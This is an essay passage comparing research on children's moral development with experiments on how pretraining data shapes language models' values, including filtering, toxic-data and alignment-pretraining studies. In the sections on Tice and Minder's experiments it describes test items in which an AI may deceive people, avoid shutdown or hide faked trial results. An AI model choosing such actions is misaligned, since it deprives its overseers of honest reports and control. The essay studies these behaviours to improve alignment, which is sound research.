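In a later version of *Nature &lt; Nurture for AIs*, Viteri quotes an objection by Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, that a human-like childhood requires the child to do certain things, and programmers would have to build in whatever makes an AI do them. Much of the result would then come from nature.

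In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes describes a program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chess set, then spends ten years playing against itself. The program will learn only about chess, however loving the family is. He also points out that most children play together because they want to, not because anyone makes them. A model that only predicts what people say would learn when people say "I'm hungry", but it would never say it out of hunger.

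Viteri replies that programmers must put something in, but that they can keep it minimal. They could shape how the AI interacts with its surroundings without coding its actions or moral rules.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as nature and what counts as nurture. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, and that procedure includes the choice of which outcomes to reward. In a child, many of the corresponding rewards, such as relief at being picked up or pleasure in company, are inborn. Two people could agree that the training procedure largely determines an AI's values and still disagree about whether a loving home would help. Byrnes's objection seems right on that narrower question. Gopnik's carers also work with children who already have human drives. The objection applies less to Turner and Pope's proposal, because an account of how people come to care about others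 can include the drives they were born with.

### What evidence about children can show about other learners

The studies of deprived children compare people who had different experiences but the same basic biology. Let *V*(*d*, *s*) stand for how much a learner comes to care about others. Here *d* is 1 if the learner has human drives and 0 if it does not, and *s* is 1 if it receives a particular social input and 0 if it does not. At best, deprivation studies estimate

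*V*(1, 1) − *V*(1, 0)

An argument about an AI without human drives needs

*V*(0, 1) − *V*(0, 0)

Even if studies of deprived children showed how a social input affects what children care about, the finding would apply to an AI without human drives only if the input had the same effect without those drives. The input would have no such effect on a chess program, however large its effect on children. The studies have not established this effect even in children, because they could rarely isolate one social input and seldom measured what the children cared about.

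Even if a child needs a responsive carer to develop concern for others, having one may not be sufficient. The carer's effect may also depend on the child's own tendency to cry, cling and look for comfort. Giving an AI the equivalent of a carer would not supply those tendencies.

An input that children need may be unnecessary for a different learner. People must get vitamin C from food, but rats make their own. So even if Bowlby was right to compare a mother's love to a vitamin, an AI might acquire concern for others another way, such as from what people have written about one another. Most of those writers were raised by parents, so their text reflects some of the results of an upbringing the model never had. Conversely, a learner without human drives might need explicit moral teaching that most children could do without.

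Some kinds of social input have rough counterparts in how language models are trained. Pretraining text contains conversation, though the model reads it without taking part. Post-training resembles moral correction because developers reward some answers over others. But a carer's response to distress has no clear counterpart, because a language model has no hunger or cortisol for a carer to reduce. The bond with one lasting carer that Bowlby thought essential has no clear counterpart either.

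The studies of deaf children suggest that conversation helps people to understand other minds. Unlike most of those children, language models have had vast amounts of language and no family, yet they still learn something about morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish five kinds of moral concern in the internal activity of seven models that had not yet had post-training. This shows that predicting text is enough for a model to represent moral categories, but it provides little evidence about the model's motives.

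### General damage in a model

A language model can be generally impaired, as a child can be by hunger, if it has too little training text, training text of poor quality, or too few *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned). A model impaired in any of these ways might choose the cruel option in a test because it did not understand the story.

Comparing finished models is a little like comparing orphanages with families, because several things differ at once. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models, which score other models' answers during post-training. Those built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of language model, differed in the weight they gave to agency (roughly, personal achievement) and communion (roughly, ties with others). The researchers conclude that pretraining creates value biases that later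 training cannot easily remove. But Llama and Gemma come from different companies and differ in design and training as well as in the text they learned from, so the choice between them is a bundled exposure.

AI researchers can train the same model several times and change one thing each time, which gives them the separate groups that studies of orphanages lack.

### An ablation of moral text

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one component or one kind of training data from an AI system and measures what changes. To find out whether a model needs moral text to make moral choices, researchers could train three models of the same design on the same number of tokens, repeating text to fill any gaps.

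| Training text (invented scores) | Moral choices | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 70 |
| Moral text removed | 60 | 66 |
| Same amount of other text removed | 76 | 66 |

Removing moral text from the training data lowers a model's moral score by 20 points. Removing the same amount of other text lowers it by 4, so only 16 of the 20 points are due to the moral content. The two models read equally well, so the 16 points are unlikely to come from general damage.

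Removing text at random is an imperfect control because it thins out every subject slightly, while the ablation removes one subject almost completely. Researchers could train a fourth model without a whole subject that has no special moral content, such as gardening. They would also need to match the removed texts for style and quality, so that the ablation doesn't remove good novels while the control removes advertisements.

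The result would be harder to interpret if the model trained without moral text also scored only 55 on reading comprehension. Stories about promises and betrayals may teach a model to follow people's motives. If so, removing them would lower moral scores partly by lowering comprehension, and adjusting for comprehension would hide that part of the effect. Pairing each moral question with an equally difficult question about something else would be more useful. Peterson and Siegal did much the same when they compared the false-belief test with a test about a photograph.

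Deciding which text counts as moral is probably the hardest part. If researchers remove only explicit discussion of right and wrong, the model will still read apologies, thank-you letters and stories that end badly for the villain. If they remove those too, they lose most novels and a great deal of conversation, and the ablation, like deprivation, removes many things at once. Post-training could also restore some of what they removed, since it usually includes examples of refusing harmful requests, so they would need to test the models before and after it.

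Finally, the researchers could restore the missing text by training the reduced models on moral text. For comparison, they would also train them on an unrelated subject that was new to both.

| Result for the model that had no moral text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It quickly makes moral choices as well as the control | It lacked something that it could learn at any time |
| It stays behind on moral choices but learns the other subject normally | Moral text may have more effect early in training |
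| It learns both slowly | The removal did general damage |

Stating these predictions in advance would keep researchers from counting both recovery and persistence as support for the same theory. As in the Jamaican trial, recovery alone would not show what caused the gap, which is another reason to include the control model.

### Experiments that vary harmful text

The best-known pretraining experiments of 2025 and 2026 use parts of this design. However, their main comparisons do not remove moral text as such, and they do not include a model trained with an equal amount of random text removed instead.

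O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about an area of biology with dangerous uses. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model saw the same amount. In another version, they replaced the documents removed from the final stage with acceptable biology texts, which kept the amount of scientific writing similar and matched the removed documents more closely than random text would have.

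The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject. The researchers saw no decline on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading, so general damage does not explain the result. The models could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer, which shows that they lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them. They also learned the subject slowly when the researchers later trained them on it. But this further training was tiny compared with the original pretraining, so the slow learning does not imply that a sensitive period had closed.

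The experiment also shows how easily a multiple-choice test can mislead. On the original version of the main test, a program that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among four answers. The researchers therefore left out items that other models could answer without seeing the question. Tests of moral choice may have similar flaws, for example if the kind answer is usually longer.

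These results may not apply to values. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A general tendency does not require precise knowledge, so a model can show it without those documents. Concern for others seems more like a tendency than a fact. If so, a model might learn it from many kinds of ordinary writing, and removing explicit moral discussion might change little.

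Removing examples of bad behaviour could be counterproductive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on the same clean text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the training data, and the researchers trained each version twice. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including *steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

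| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on toxic posts was more toxic at first but easier to correct. It had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so the researchers could steer it away from toxicity with less effect on everything else. The benefit of steering began to shrink when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data.

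Li and colleagues found that adding a moderate amount of toxic text to the training data changed general ability little. Scores on a broad test of knowledge improved slightly, while the model's error in predicting ordinary text rose from 2.60 to 2.62. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but increased the error much more, to 3.23 in the model trained with toxic text and 2.88 in the model trained without it. Because the amount of clean text was held constant, models trained with toxic text also saw more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. A model trained with the same amount of extra clean text would have shown whether the quantity mattered.

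Researchers running the proposed ablation should therefore treat accounts of cruelty separately from praise of kindness. A filter for "moral text" might remove both, and removing one could have the opposite effect from removing the other.

### Experiments that add examples of good behaviour

Descriptions of AI might also influence a model's conduct. To study this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They removed most discussion of AI (about 9% of the text in the main stage) from one model's training data and filled the gap by repeating other text. They added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the training data of two others. In these documents, AI systems behave either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

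Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The researchers based the added documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | New questions |
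|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The two models with added documents are good controls for each other because each received about the same amount of invented text about AI. The difference between 51% and 9% must therefore come mainly from what the documents described.

The differences among the higher figures are harder to interpret because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. Scores of 45% and 51% could therefore reflect confusion as much as bad inclinations, whereas a score of 9% cannot come from guessing.

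After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It averaged 45% across seven tests of ability, against 49% for the ordinary model. It scored 74% rather than 85% on school science and 55% rather than 66% on physical common sense, but almost the same on general knowledge. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance. The model trained without discussion of AI averaged 48%, so general damage probably does not explain its lower rate of misaligned choices.

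The researchers say the test measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model trained on many stories about well-behaved assistants will predict good behaviour. As in the trust game, this expectation is a belief, not a value. The distinction is less clear for a language model, because the answers it gives as an assistant come from its predictions of what the assistant would say. Changing those predictions may therefore change how it acts as an assistant.

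Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to measuring values. They had another AI system write first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in their training text, judging the content by a set of written principles, and inserted these into the documents as comments by an assistant. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text.

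The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas that neither the documents nor the reflections had targeted. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The researchers used many such choices to work out how each model ranked 16 values. Models with reflections throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first and chose the risky or harmful option less often than the other models, which put learning and creativity first.

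The researchers tested whether any added comments would have had the same effect by trying plain summaries and third-person reflections instead in smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters. Neither improved adherence to the written principles much, so the first-person, moral content seems to have mattered, rather than the extra text alone. But the change in the ranking of values appeared only in models with 3 billion parameters, and nobody has yet run the same check on those, where it would be most informative.

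The effect largely disappeared from the dilemmas when the post-training examples did not resemble the assistant in the reflections. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened it in every model, though models with reflections throughout pretraining stayed ahead. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar test of whether values from documents favourable to animals survive later training on other subjects. The researchers caution that their main comparison is between whole training methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the data's form.

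### Whether models have sensitive periods

Evidence of a sensitive period in children would not show that models have one too. A child's brain changes with age whatever the child experiences, while a model changes only when developers train it. Any sensitive period in a model would have to come from what it had already learned or from how developers schedule its training.

The two experiments that added good examples gave different results on timing. Minder and colleagues compared reflections spread throughout pretraining with the same reflections added only near the end. The 3-billion-parameter models given reflections throughout chose the risky option in the dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than those given them late. But the late reflections protected models at least as well against users who tried to trick them into helping with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues found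 that adding their documents only during the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as many tokens of invented text, worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with the late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Tice's documents described situations like those in the questions, so a model might learn what it needed quickly at any stage. The dilemmas required a model to apply general principles to unfamiliar situations, which may take wider experience. The training schedules also differed. Developers usually reduce the *learning rate*, which sets how much each example changes the model, towards the end of pretraining. Minder's late reflections came during this stage, whereas Tice's team raised the learning rate again before its final stage.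 Late examples may have had less effect in Minder's models simply because the learning rate was lower by then.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of early exposure. The models with reflections "from the start" kept receiving them until the end, so their exposure began earlier and also covered more of training. A better test would give one model all its moral text in the first tenth of training and another model the same text in the last tenth, with the same learning rate and equal training on other subjects. Researchers who train models can vary the timing of exposure separately from its length, whereas ERA could not separate the timing of deprivation from its length.

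*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tests the effect of timing using small, artificial systems of rules. The researchers gave models the same amount of misaligned data, distributed differently over pretraining, then trained them all on aligned examples. By the end of pretraining, the models produced similar amounts of misaligned text in free writing, but the order of the data affected how well they followed the rules in tests designed to trigger them. At least in simple systems, timing can therefore matter even when ordinary behaviour looks the same.

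### What the tests measure

| Experiment | Parameters | What changed in the text | What the tests measured | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Removed an area of biology | Knowledge | No decline seen |
| Li and colleagues | About 1 billion | Added toxic posts | Behaviour and internal concepts | Little change before steering |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Removed or added text about AI | Choices between two described actions | Average score fell by 1 to 4 points |
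| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 and 3 billion | Added moral reflections | Adherence to principles and ranking of values | Small decline in some larger models |

The ranking of values is the closest of these to a value-relevant outcome, but it has much the same weakness as the moral judgement tasks for children. A model can select the honest option in a story without acting honestly in a long task where dishonesty would help it succeed. Minder's team calculated which option each model assigned a higher probability to, rather than asking it to write out a decision, because models this small often hedge or refuse.

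A closer counterpart to the dictator game would let a capable model earn points on a task and give up some of them to help somebody, without instructing it to help. Researchers could vary how many points helping takes and whether the situation looks like a test. They could then compare models that are equally good at the task but were trained with or without moral text.

Each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a powerful AI chip, so training four versions of the ablation three times each, to allow for chance, would take about 240,000 hours with runs of the same size. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) calls controlled comparisons of this kind prohibitively expensive in natural language at the scale needed for reliable statistics, and uses an artificial world instead. In that world, the mix of pretraining data had little effect on how widely misaligned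 behaviour spread from one kind of task to others. This might be because pretraining matters less than the other experiments suggest, or because an artificial world leaves out most of what a model could learn about people from their writing.
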